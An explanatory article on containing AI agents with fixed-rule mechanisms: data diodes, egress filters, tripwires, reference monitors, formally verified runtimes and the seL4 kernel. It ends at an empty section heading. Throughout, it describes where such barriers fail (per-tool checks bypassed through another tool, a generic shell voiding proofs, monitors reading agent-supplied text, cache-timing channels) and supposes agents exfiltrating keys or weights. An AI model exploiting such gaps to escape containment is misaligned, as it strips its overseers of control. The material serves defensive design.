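# Fixed-rule tripwires and data diodes for containing capable AI agents

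## What fixed-rule containment is

Fixed-rule containment means limiting what an AI system can affect or send by using simple mechanisms whose behaviour people have specified in advance. Examples include a gateway that passes data in only one direction, a list of permitted network addresses, a cap on the volume of outgoing data, and an alarm on a file that nobody has a reason to open. Network engineers used such mechanisms long before anyone worried about AI. But an AI system may be more capable than the people who built the barrier around it, which raises the question of whether a mechanism simple enough for those people to check can still contain it. This became a practical concern in 2026, when network barriers failed during evaluations of AI models.

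### Agents and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions on computers. A language model by itself only turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that it has no side effects and no notion of an action. A surrounding program, the runtime, supplies both. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The runtime assembles a list of messages from standing instructions, stored notes and the user's request, and passes it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, such as a request to run a command or write a file, the runtime executes the call, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime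 reaches its step limit. Everything an agent does to the world therefore goes through ordinary software and hardware, where a barrier can be placed.

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program that people do not fully trust. It is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Pirch and colleagues describe a class of products that wrap a sandbox around an existing agent without changing the agent, on the reasoning that adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone.

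In a standard example, a coding agent works in a virtual machine on a company's network. It downloads software packages, ready-made code that other programs depend on, from one internal mirror, a server that holds copies of public packages. When it finishes, it returns a patch, a file of proposed code changes, to a human. The agent can reach a 256-bit secret key. A neighbouring server holds one terabyte of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who has that file can run the model.

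In both cases the harm to prevent is exfiltration, which means moving data outside a boundary without permission. But the key fits in 64 characters of text, while the weights take up eight trillion bits, about 31 billion times as much, so a barrier that stops the weights from getting out may not stop the key.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, names two aims that are easily confused here. Complete isolation separates parties so that no information or control flows between them. Confinement lets a borrowed program use data but prevents it from releasing that data. Complete isolation would make the coding agent useless, because it could not receive packages or deliver patches. Its operators want confinement, which is much harder to achieve.

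### Why the agent's goals do not enter into it

Containment limits what an agent can affect or send, whatever the agent intends. The approach comes from a problem the US Air Force faced around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a single computer, on which many of them would write and run their own programs. A panel studied the problem. Its more detailed volume of findings, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), calls the threat a "malicious user" to avoid futile arguments over motives. The panel saw no need to distinguish a foreign spy from a disgruntled employee.

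Likewise, operators can use a barrier outside an AI agent without knowing why the agent might do harm. Training might have given it an unintended goal, someone might have planted instructions in a web page it fetched, or it might have misread the task. Operators often cannot tell which, even afterwards. According to Li and colleagues, agent designers have mostly treated the model as a cooperative component and added protections late and incompletely, whereas operating-system designers assume that a running program may be hostile.

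*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) formally distinguishes two ways to justify a safety claim. The first is to model the particular agent, which makes the claim depend on how that agent behaves. The second is to model every change that any agent could cause, so that the claim still holds if a more capable agent replaces the current one. Researchers have built formal proofs on the second basis. It appeals to people who oversee a very capable agent because they can examine the barrier even if they cannot predict the agent. However, a barrier built for a hostile agent also obstructs a well-meaning one.

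### Fixed rules compared with other controls

A fixed-rule mechanism is a barrier or alarm whose behaviour people write down in advance, with no part of it learned from data. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, illustrates the idea with a traffic light. Its full specification is complicated, with cycle times, turn arrows and coordination between junctions, but its safety rule is short: two conflicting directions never have a green light at once. An engineer can check that rule and ignore the rest. Lampson also warns that a light that stays red in all directions obeys its safety rule, but drivers lose patience and start to ignore it. Likewise, an AI operator whose barrier blocks all useful work will look for a way around it.

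A learned monitor, by contrast, is a trained model that judges another model's actions or reasoning. It can assess things that no short rule captures, such as whether a command fits the task. But nobody can list in advance what it will approve, and its input includes text that the agent controls. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in two commercial coding agents and found them sound in one respect, because the action did not go ahead when a monitor returned no usable answer. But both monitors received the text of the action under judgement, and one also received the agent's own justification for it. Li and colleagues did not try to get harmful actions past either monitor, so they have argued that this input is a weakness but have not measured any failure from it.

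Training or instructing a model to behave well changes what the agent tends to do, but not what it can do. Pirch and colleagues describe the security instructions in an agent's standing files as suggestions that later text can override, because only the model applies them. Good tendencies still help. In some tests by Li and colleagues, the model did not take a risky action even though nothing blocked it. An operator who looks only at the outcome cannot tell this from a working barrier, and may discover that there was no barrier only when a different model takes the action.

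With human approval, a person reviews each action before the agent takes it. People can judge context, but their judgement varies with attention, and an agent can produce actions faster than anyone can read them. Products ease the burden by letting a permission granted once apply to many later actions, which Li and colleagues count among the gaps in current agents.

Fixed rules are coarse. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for a monitor at the boundary between an agent and its host, observes that the legitimacy of an action often depends on where some data came from and what the user meant. A monitor can only approximate the origin of data, and nobody can specify the user's intent in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or towards allowing attacks. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) notes that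 deterministic rules give rigorous protection but cannot use an uncertain judgement, such as a classifier's output, unless someone picks an ad hoc threshold. Fixed rules therefore suit properties that a machine can establish without interpretation, such as the direction of a transfer, its destination, its size, or how often something has happened, but they do not suit judgements such as whether a patch is honest.

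### Mechanisms that prevent and mechanisms that detect

Gateways, filters and rate limits stop data or actions from passing, while tripwires and anomaly alarms let them through and report them. The table applies each to the coding agent.

| Mechanism | Definition | Role | Possible use with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Hardware that lets data pass in one direction and has no physical return path | Prevents | Packages flow in; no request flows out |
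| One-way gateway | A data diode together with the computers on each side that adapt ordinary traffic to it | Prevents | One computer sends copies of packages through the diode; another reassembles them near the agent |
| Egress filter | A rule that decides which outbound connections or messages may leave | Prevents | The virtual machine can open connections only to the mirror |
| Rate limit | A cap on how much data, or how many actions, may pass in a given time | Prevents, above the cap | Only a set number of megabytes can leave each day |
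| Tripwire | An alarm on an event that has no legitimate reason to occur | Detects | The alarm sounds if anything opens a decoy password file |
| Anomaly alarm | An alarm on activity that departs from a stated picture of normal behaviour | Detects | The alarm sounds at ten times the usual number of package requests |

The egress filter in the table uses an allowlist, which means it permits only listed destinations or actions and refuses everything else. An anomaly alarm counts as a fixed-rule mechanism only if people define normal behaviour themselves, and is a learned monitor if a model learns that definition from data.

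The value of detection depends on the response it allows. *Kairos* notes that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent. If an alarm sounds one second after a key has left, the operators cannot get the key back, though the alarm may prompt them to replace it. A terabyte takes much longer to move, so an alarm at the start of the transfer could leave time to cut the connection. Lampson gives detection a supporting role because some risk remains even in a technically sound system and has to be managed through surveillance, auditing and fallback procedures. He also notes that logs grow too large and are hard to interpret.

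"Tripwire" here always means an alarm. In some company safety policies, the word instead means a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging a preventive barrier comes from the same Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which set out the idea of a reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program that makes requests, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. In the coding agent's row, the cell for the mirror would hold "fetch", the cell for the patch would hold "write", and the cell for the server with the weights would be empty.

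The key is a harder case if the agent is allowed to read it. The monitor correctly lets the agent read the key and write a patch, but neither check shows whether the patch contains the key. Lampson therefore separates access control, which works like a guard at a door, from a stricter "flow" model, which stops data from affecting anything at a lower level of secrecy. The flow model is so conservative that it also forbids many actions that would leak nothing.

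Anderson set three conditions on any mechanism that implements a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that the contained program can alter protects nothing. It must run on every access; if designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny. It must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests are complete, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

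The demand for smallness reflects the panel's low opinion of testing by attack. Teams of friendly attackers had succeeded against every system the panel knew they had tried. The panel argued that if a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill. That argument is stronger when the contained agent is more skilled than the testers.

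A Honeywell computer of the period, the HIS 635 with the GCOS III operating system, met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not run on every access. The operating system was too large to serve as the reference monitor itself. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded, which showed that the system was not tamperproof.

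Li and colleagues applied Anderson's conditions to the coding agents of 2026. Rules in the prompt meet none of the conditions, because those rules reach the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted data they should control. A mechanism must be outside the model to meet the conditions, but not every outside mechanism meets them.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every effect the agent can have passes through the barrier. Li and colleagues found that current products did not meet this condition because access checks sat in individual tools. Each check worked as designed but covered only its own path, so an agent blocked from writing a file through one tool could write it through another.

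According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the check, and isolation ensures this. "The agent" here must include the model, the code that drives it and every process that either starts. For the coding agent, the check belongs at the edge of the virtual machine, which all traffic must cross regardless of the tool that produced it. *Kairos* likewise places its monitor on the host and runs it on every event in both directions.

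Even complete mediation covers only the events that the designers defined. The formal guarantees in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) hold only under complete mediation, and they exclude content hidden inside permitted messages. So a filter can check every network connection the coding agent opens without checking what the patch contains.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is all the hardware, software, settings and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* more narrowly, as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Settings and people belong in the trusted base too, because a wrong allowlist entry or a careless administrator can defeat a barrier even when all its components work. Anderson acknowledged that the reference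 monitor assumes, among other things, working hardware, physical security, protected communications and reliable identification of users. He also warned that whoever builds or maintains the underlying software could leave a hidden entrance in it.

Even a one-line rule can have a very large trusted base, and the size of the base depends on what one claims the rule guarantees. If the claim is only that the coding agent's virtual machine opens no connection except to the mirror, the base consists of the physical machine, the software that simulates the virtual one, the filter with its allowlist, and the administrators who can change any of these. The claim that nothing the agent sends can reach the internet adds the mirror to the base if the mirror has its own outside connections. The claim that the key never leaves the company also adds the person who receives the patch.

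## What can be proved about a barrier without trusting the agent

None of these trusted bases includes the coding agent. Nobody knows how to prove that a large trained model will never try to send the key anywhere, but the barrier is ordinary software and hardware, which engineers have been proving facts about for decades.

### The impossibility theorem

The best-known argument that containment is mathematically impossible is about programs rather than barriers. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

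Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always correctly determine whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then carries out a harmful act. T is a pure calculation and harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when T stops. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore determine whether T stops on I. This would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

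Alfonseca and colleagues need an assumption and a definition to conclude from this theorem that superintelligence cannot be contained. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes this assumption. It argues that the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers routinely prove things about particular programs and could design an AI system that never runs arbitrary ones. This is correct, but it offers little reassurance about a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs.

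The definition matters more for barriers. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The second requirement creates the difficulty, because an operator willing to block some harmless programs does not need Harm. The coding agent's egress filter compares the destination of each connection with an allowlist. The comparison always finishes, and it gives the same result for the same destination whichever program made the request. The filter will refuse a harmless agent requesting a public documentation page that is not on the list, just as it refuses a hostile one trying to send the weights out. It therefore does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, but it does contain the agent in the ordinary sense of limiting what the agent can affect, though it also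 blocks some harmless work.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this option, such as sealing an AI in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, but worry that doing so would forgo the AI's benefits. Their disagreement with a defender of fixed rules is therefore about how much useful work an AI can still do under crude rules, which computability theory does not settle.

The theorem does apply to the patches in the example. A patch is part of a program, so no procedure can correctly sort all possible patches into harmful and harmless. The filter can still check where a patch goes, and a reviewer can reject every patch they don't fully understand, a rule that also errs towards refusal.

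### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A preventive barrier monitors each step a program takes and blocks any step that would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out a limit on the rules that any such mechanism can enforce. His result covers firewalls, reference monitors and most protections in operating systems and hardware. These mechanisms have information only about the steps so far in the current run, not about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different data.

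The rule must therefore accept or reject each run without reference to other runs. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation too, because the program might stop at that point and the monitor cannot wait to see whether later steps would make the run acceptable. Whenever the rule rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act. Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. The "bad thing" need not be harmful, so "No package name contains the letter q" is a safety property.

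Schneider's standard example is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, so it has to store a single bit. In the first state it allows any action, and a file read moves it to the second. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates a program that tries to send a message.

An allowlist is a safety property, violated by a connection to an unlisted address. A daily cap on outgoing data is also a safety property, violated by the byte that takes the total over the limit, and the monitor needs a counter to enforce it. "The agent eventually delivers its patch" is not a safety property, because the patch may still arrive after any delay. A monitor cannot enforce it, since stopping the agent from acting does not make it deliver the patch.

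Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The violation is well defined, but a monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this limit into the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The coding agent presents a similar but worse problem. A filter at the edge of the virtual machine can block a connection, but it usually has no record of which files the agent has read inside, so it cannot enforce "no sending after reading the key".

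Forbidding more actions never violates a safety property. Operators can therefore run several monitors together and enforce all their rules at once. A stricter rule also enforces any looser one, so a monitor that permits nothing would enforce every such rule.

"No information about the key leaves" is not a safety property, because it cannot be judged from each run by itself. Suppose the agent's patch sets a timeout to seven seconds. The patch leaks part of the key if the agent chose seven because of a digit in the key, but reveals nothing if the agent would have written seven whatever the key was. These two runs can match step for step and differ only in what the agent would have done with another key. According to Schneider, a monitor installed to prevent information flow actually enforces a different rule, strict enough to imply that no information flows. "No sending after reading the key"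 is such a rule, but it would also stop the agent from delivering any patch once it had read the key. An operator would do better to keep the key where the agent cannot read it.

### Noninterference

The exact version of "no information leaks" is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for a machine with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states the definition as a comparison. Take any sequence of actions α, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with the first group's actions deleted. Start the machine from the same state each time, run both sequences, and then let a member of the second group perform some action a. The machine is secure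 if, for every α and every a,

output(α, a) = output(purge(α), a).

For example, a computer might run both confidential and public jobs and show any public user how many jobs it has run today. Two confidential jobs and one public job run, and then a public user asks for the count.

| Design | Reply after the full sequence | Reply with the confidential jobs deleted | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
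| One counter for all jobs | 3 | 1 | Fails |
| A separate counter for public jobs | 1 | 1 | Holds for this sequence |

The single counter lets public users learn something about the confidential side. A check on individual accesses would not detect this, because no confidential job sent a message and nobody opened a file without permission.

The "unwinding theorem" of Goguen and Meseguer, which Rushby proves again, lets one prove noninterference for a whole machine by checking single steps instead of comparing every possible sequence of actions. Two states are alike for a user if that user cannot tell them apart. Noninterference holds if alike states give the user the same output, the same action takes alike states to alike states, and an action by someone who must not interfere with the user leaves the user's view unchanged. The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence. The single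 counter breaks the last condition, because one confidential job changes the number that a public user would get.

So people can prove noninterference in advance by analysing the machine, even though no monitor can enforce exactly that rule as the machine runs. The proof needs more care when the machine contains an agent about which it assumes nothing. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a rule about the whole set of runs a system can produce a hyperproperty, and gives the example of a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they do not depend on the secret. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret every time, even though each of its runs was already a possible run of the original system.

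A proof can model the agent as free to write any patch, so that each actual agent is a restriction of the model. If the rule is a safety property, a proof that allows for every action an agent could take also holds for each actual agent. The proof does not carry over if the rule is only that the set of possible patches must not depend on the key, since a particular agent that always copies the key into its patch would break that rule. If the barrier keeps the key from the agent altogether, the key cannot influence anything the agent does, and a noninterference proof about the barrier can hold for all agents.

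### A proof that covers every action

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an agent's runtime. It covers only rules about the action, the event it causes at the boundary, and the state of the system before and after. All of these rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense.

Moon and Varshney begin by replacing the AI model with a procedure that has no code. They use Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks proofs about programs written in it. Dafny lets a programmer declare what type of value a procedure returns without writing its code, and the verifier must then allow for every value of that type. Here the type is the list of actions that the runtime offers. The agent's training, skill and plans don't affect the proof, because the runtime receives only one action from the list at a time, and the proof has to hold for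 every action in every order.

The rule is a formula Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false of a single step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action, e is the event that crosses the boundary, and s′ is the state after. A refused action counts as an event with no effect. Because the formula includes e, the rule constrains what the runtime emits as well as what it writes in its own records.

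Moon and Varshney then describe the system as a simple abstract machine and again in detail. They prove that every sequence of actions in the abstract machine obeys the rule, by showing that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it. They also prove that the detailed machine refines the abstract one, meaning that their starting states correspond and that, for every step the detailed machine can take, the abstract machine has a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state. Finally, they prove that if the abstract step obeys the rule, the detailed step does too.

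The theorem then takes only a few lines to prove. Every run of the detailed machine matches some run of the abstract machine step by step. Every run of the abstract machine obeys the rule, so every run of the detailed machine does too. The argument assumes nothing about where the actions come from. Dafny checks both proofs and compiles the verified code into Python, with a small piece of code connecting it to the real model.

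Moon and Varshney verified an interface with four types of action for PocketFlow, a minimalist agent framework whose author advertises it as 100 lines long. They proved that the agent reads files only inside one designated folder, calls only tools on an allowlist, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps. They also fed the compiled program mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. A competent programmer could write the three checks in an afternoon, but the proof also guarantees that no sequence of actions through this interface gets past them.

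Proofs of this kind have usually taken specialists a great deal of manual work, but here language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two example workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions, the models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow and accepted every final proof.

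### A rule that checked nothing

Dafny can confirm that a proof establishes a rule, but a person still has to decide whether the rule is worth having. A worthless rule is more likely when a language model writes the specification, because a model with access to the program's code may just describe whatever the code does. Moon and Varshney therefore withheld the code from the models that wrote the rules. They also required each specification to pass three automatic checks: it had to be well-formed, its proof had to fail when the pipeline removed the proof's substance, and its proof had to fail when the pipeline inserted a deliberate error.

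For comparison, they also ran the pipeline with the code visible, and in one of those runs a safety rule passed while checking nothing. The sensitive action in the document workflow was reading a document, and each document had to be on a list of allowed documents. The template the models used to build their rules had a record of tool calls and a list of allowed tools, but no place for documents. Without the code, the models treated reading a document as a tool call, which was clumsy but produced a rule that worked. With the code, they distinguished documents from tools and left the record of tool calls empty. "Every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof and all three automatic checks passed, but the rule put no limit on which documents the agent could read.

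Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can actually occur. That would catch this case, but not a rule that applies to real events and permits too much.

They name three ways a deployment can still fail. The proof that the detailed machine refines the abstract one may fail, which Dafny reports before deployment. An effect may also reach the outside world without passing through the interface, or the rule may not express what the operators wanted, as with the documents, and Dafny gives no warning of either.

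The second possibility is again the complete-mediation condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover files or network connections that the agent can reach directly, or bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. Schneider similarly warned that his example rule, "no sending after reading a file", has its plain meaning only if somebody has found every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in a widely used operating-system kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026, and they recommend putting a sandbox underneath the verified layer. They argue that a more capable agent cannot weaken the guarantee at the interface. They are right about the theorem, but its assumptions might be less likely to hold with a more capable agent.

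### What a general shell does to the guarantee

A narrower interface allows a stronger guarantee. Suppose the coding agent's runtime offers four actions: fetch a named package from the mirror, read a file in the project folder, write a file in the project folder, and submit a patch. A proof in the style of Moon and Varshney could establish that every fetch goes to the mirror, every read and write stays inside the folder, and every submitted patch goes only to the reviewer. The agent cannot reach the server that holds the model weights, because none of the four actions lets it request access.

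But a coding agent also has to compile programs and run tests, so a developer adds a fifth action, "run a command", which accepts any text and passes it to a shell, the program through which users give commands to an operating system. Dafny would still accept the proof, because every fetch action still goes to the mirror and every read action still stays in the folder. But a command can also open files and network connections, and the rules don't cover these because they apply only to read and fetch actions. The proof now guarantees only that the agent acts through five kinds of action, one of which can do anything the virtual machine permits. Moon and Varshney make the more general point that a generic shell reduces the guarantee to one about the shell.

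The developer might write a rule about the commands themselves. A rule about what a command will do once it runs is a rule about arbitrary programs, and the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues shows that no procedure can always decide such a rule correctly. A short list of permitted commands avoids that problem, but a command that runs the project's tests also runs code that the agent has written.

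The remaining option is to let the agent run anything and rely on the filter at the edge of the virtual machine. The guarantee then depends on the software that isolates the virtual machine.

### The seL4 kernel

Proofs exist for software of that kind as well. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that separates programs from one another and controls their access to memory and devices. The seL4 project's first main proof, completed in 2009, established that the kernel's C code does what the specification requires and nothing else. For some configurations, further proofs show that the machine code matches the C code, and that a program running on the kernel cannot change another program's data without authorisation, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information. These proofs do not assume that the programs behave well, much as Moon and Varshney do not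 assume it of the model.

NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the work took place, presented the part about information as a noninterference theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. It was the first such theorem for a general-purpose kernel. The theorem applied only if devices could not write to memory directly or send interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current work), and if the communication channels between the separated parts stayed fixed.

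The project's record since then is the best available evidence that such proofs are useful in practice. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, people found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code, and in mature configurations that the proofs did not cover. The same project produced both kinds of code, so it is hard to attribute the difference to better programmers. The verified kernel is far smaller than the 1970s system that failed Anderson's conditions, which is a large part of why a complete proof was feasible.

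seL4's developers found defects in configurations that the proofs don't cover, including the version for several processor cores and the support for virtual machines on Intel-type processors. A company server that hosts a coding agent's virtual machine would very likely use both, so it could run seL4 and still depend on code that nobody has verified.

Even a verified seL4 configuration depends on assumptions, which *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as modelled, has not been tampered with, and stays within its operating conditions. A device that can write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs verification too. If a chip is faulty or a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer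 describes the machine. Other systems depend on similar assumptions, and a short, explicit list helps reviewers know where to look.

The proof of confidentiality also covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, and its developers acknowledge that timing is not among them. When a program uses memory, it changes the contents of the cache, a small store of fast memory that it may share with other programs. Another program may then learn something about the first from delays in its own memory accesses. In June 2026, Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* still described obstacles to proving that the kernel prevents this.

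## One-way gateways and data diodes

A data diode allows data to move in only one direction, and it enforces this rule without relying on any software. An inspector can check most of what its guarantee depends on by looking at the cables, whereas seL4's guarantees rest on formal proofs about its code. The diode's rule is crude, though, so an operator has to decide which way the diode should face and how to manage without any traffic in the other direction.

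### How the hardware works

A typical optical network link uses two fibres, one for each direction. The device at each end has a transmitting port, where a light-emitting diode turns electrical signals into flashes of light, and a receiving port, where a sensor turns flashes back into electrical signals. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes a data diode that Stevens made by leaving out one of the fibres. He calls this omission the essential feature of the device.

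Software on the receiving computer can still tell its transmitter to flash, but no fibre carries the light to the other side. Stevens says an inspector should verify that no fibre runs from the receiving side's transmitter to the sending side's sensor, and that nobody has replaced the receiving side's sensor with a part that can also emit light. If both conditions hold, the data on the receiving side stays confidential even with malicious software on both computers. Curt Nilsen, who built a similar device at a US national laboratory, makes the second point in Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, where he says the link is one-way "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". For the same reason, Stevens rules out equipment that sends and receives through the same optical component over a single fibre.

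Ordinary network equipment is built for two-way links and will not start unless it detects incoming light. Stevens solved this by adding a third device that only shines a steady signal into the sender's sensor. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, used an optical splitter to feed some of the sender's light back to it, and covered the receiver's unused transmitting port with electrical tape. Their parts cost about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

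A firewall can enforce the same direction of flow, but its rule is software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall may be able to change the rule, and an administrator can change it by mistake. Buyers cannot rely on a product's name to know which kind of device they are getting. NIST's *Data Diode* glossary entry lists "unidirectional gateway" as another name for a data diode. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which makes diodes, disagrees. It says the industry coined that term for products that fall short of the certification standards for true diodes, and that such products may be any mix of hardware and software.

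### What is lost with the return path

Most network programs use a protocol called TCP, in which the two computers exchange messages to open a connection before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends whatever is missing. A diode blocks the receiver's replies, so the sender has to use a simpler protocol, UDP, which sends packets without needing a reply.

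Even a tiny rate of packet loss matters on a one-way link, because the receiver cannot request missing packets. A one-gigabyte file fills about 714,000 packets of 1,400 bytes each. If each packet independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being lost, the file would arrive intact only about half the time, since 0.999999 to the power of 714,000 is roughly 0.49. Sending every packet twice would reduce the chance of an incomplete file to less than one in a million, since both copies of a packet would have to be lost, but it would also halve the link's usable capacity. Forward error correction uses less capacity. In its simplest form, the sender follows two packets with a third that combines them bit by bit, so the receiver can rebuild any one of the three from the other two.

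Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their diode and found that packets were often lost in clusters rather than independently, which can defeat a scheme that expects to repair one loss at a time. The fibre caused almost none of these losses; 99.99% occurred because the receiving program was too slow to process what arrived. With netcat, a basic tool that adds no protection, 93.89% of transfers succeeded. Two programs with forward error correction were also unreliable in their default settings, though Story and den Besten found settings that fixed this. Stevens had advised slowing the sender down if the receiver could not keep up, but Story and den Besten found cases in which slower sending made transfers less reliable.

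Stevens's own software numbered each transmission. It sent a short message giving the type, length and serial number of the data, then the data itself, then another short message marking the end. A program on the receiving side could then list the missing serial numbers, but it had no way to send the list back, so a person had to carry it.

A one-way gateway adds computers that hide the diode's one-way link from ordinary programs. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes software on each side of the diode that imitates TCP's handshakes and acknowledgements. The sending program therefore gets its acknowledgement from the computer on its own side, which doesn't show whether the data crossed. According to NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry, the software also copies databases and imitates servers.

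For the coding agent, the gateway would have to imitate the package mirror. Requests for packages cannot cross the diode, so the outer computer must send copies of everything the agent might need in advance. The inner computer stores the copies and answers requests as the real mirror would. If the outer computer has not sent a package, the agent has to do without it. None of this software is part of the trusted base for the claim that data flows one way. If it fails, packages arrive late, damaged or not at all, but the key does not get out through the diode.

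### From defence networks to power plants

Diodes came out of military networks, where people working with secrets also needed information from less secret systems. Stevens traces the idea to a 1988 paper on "digital diodes". He also describes the US Naval Research Laboratory's data pump, which keeps a narrow return channel for acknowledgements and so loses the diode's guarantee that nothing flows back. According to *Starlight*, a history by the Australian defence research organisation DST Group, Mark Anderson and colleagues there invented a family of one-way devices in 1992, and more than 4,500 were in daily use by October 2002. Nilsen's device at Sandia came from arms control, where he wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to people on both classified and unclassified computers.

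Industrial plants mostly use diodes the other way round, to let measurements out while blocking anything that could interfere with the machinery. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) offers a one-way gateway as an alternative to a firewall. In its layered model of a plant, a gateway between layers 2 and 3 may protect equipment in the lower layers from an attack on the business systems above. Story and den Besten report that US nuclear regulations mention diodes frequently. The regulator's main guide on the subject, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, treats cyber security as defence in depth, meaning several barriers in series. Outside nuclear power and government, diodes are less common than other security products. An industry survey cited by Story and den Besten attributes this to a reputation for complexity and cost.

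Diodes also have some of the strongest certifications in computer security. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. In 2005 a Starlight product became the first security device to reach the highest, EAL7, according to DST Group, whose researchers supplied the mathematical proofs that the design met its security objectives. Makers of more recent diodes claim EAL7 with additions. Wesselingh (2023) defines what evaluators should check in one of these, the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode. A certificate applies only to particular models. In a data sheet, for example, BAE Systems claims EAL7 for its 100-megabit and 1-gigabit diodes but not for the 10-gigabit version. A certificate also doesn't cover the network that a customer builds around the device.

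### A diode facing inward

Suppose the operators install a diode that lets data into the coding agent's network but not out. The diode stops the key as reliably as it stops the weights, because there is no fibre to carry a message of any size out. Story and den Besten connect this arrangement to the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal theory of military secrecy. The model implies that if information cannot leave a system, the system's secrets stay confidential even after an attacker has taken control of it. An operator who fears the agent itself is hostile can rely on the same result.

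But the agent's network is still exposed to whatever comes in. Stevens notes that imported malicious code could destroy data or overload the receiving system, but not leak anything. In the example, a package with planted instructions might cause the agent to attack every machine it can reach. If the server with the weights is on the agent's side of the diode, the agent could delete or corrupt the weights but not publish them through the diode.

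The patch is the main difficulty, since the agent is useless if its work never leaves. A person could read the patch on a screen and retype it, or carry it out on a drive. The diode does not affect either route, but it does force all output into a form that people can limit. A reviewer who retypes 50 lines of code cannot carry out the weights by accident but could easily carry out the key, so the key's safety depends on what the patch contains.

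### A diode facing outward

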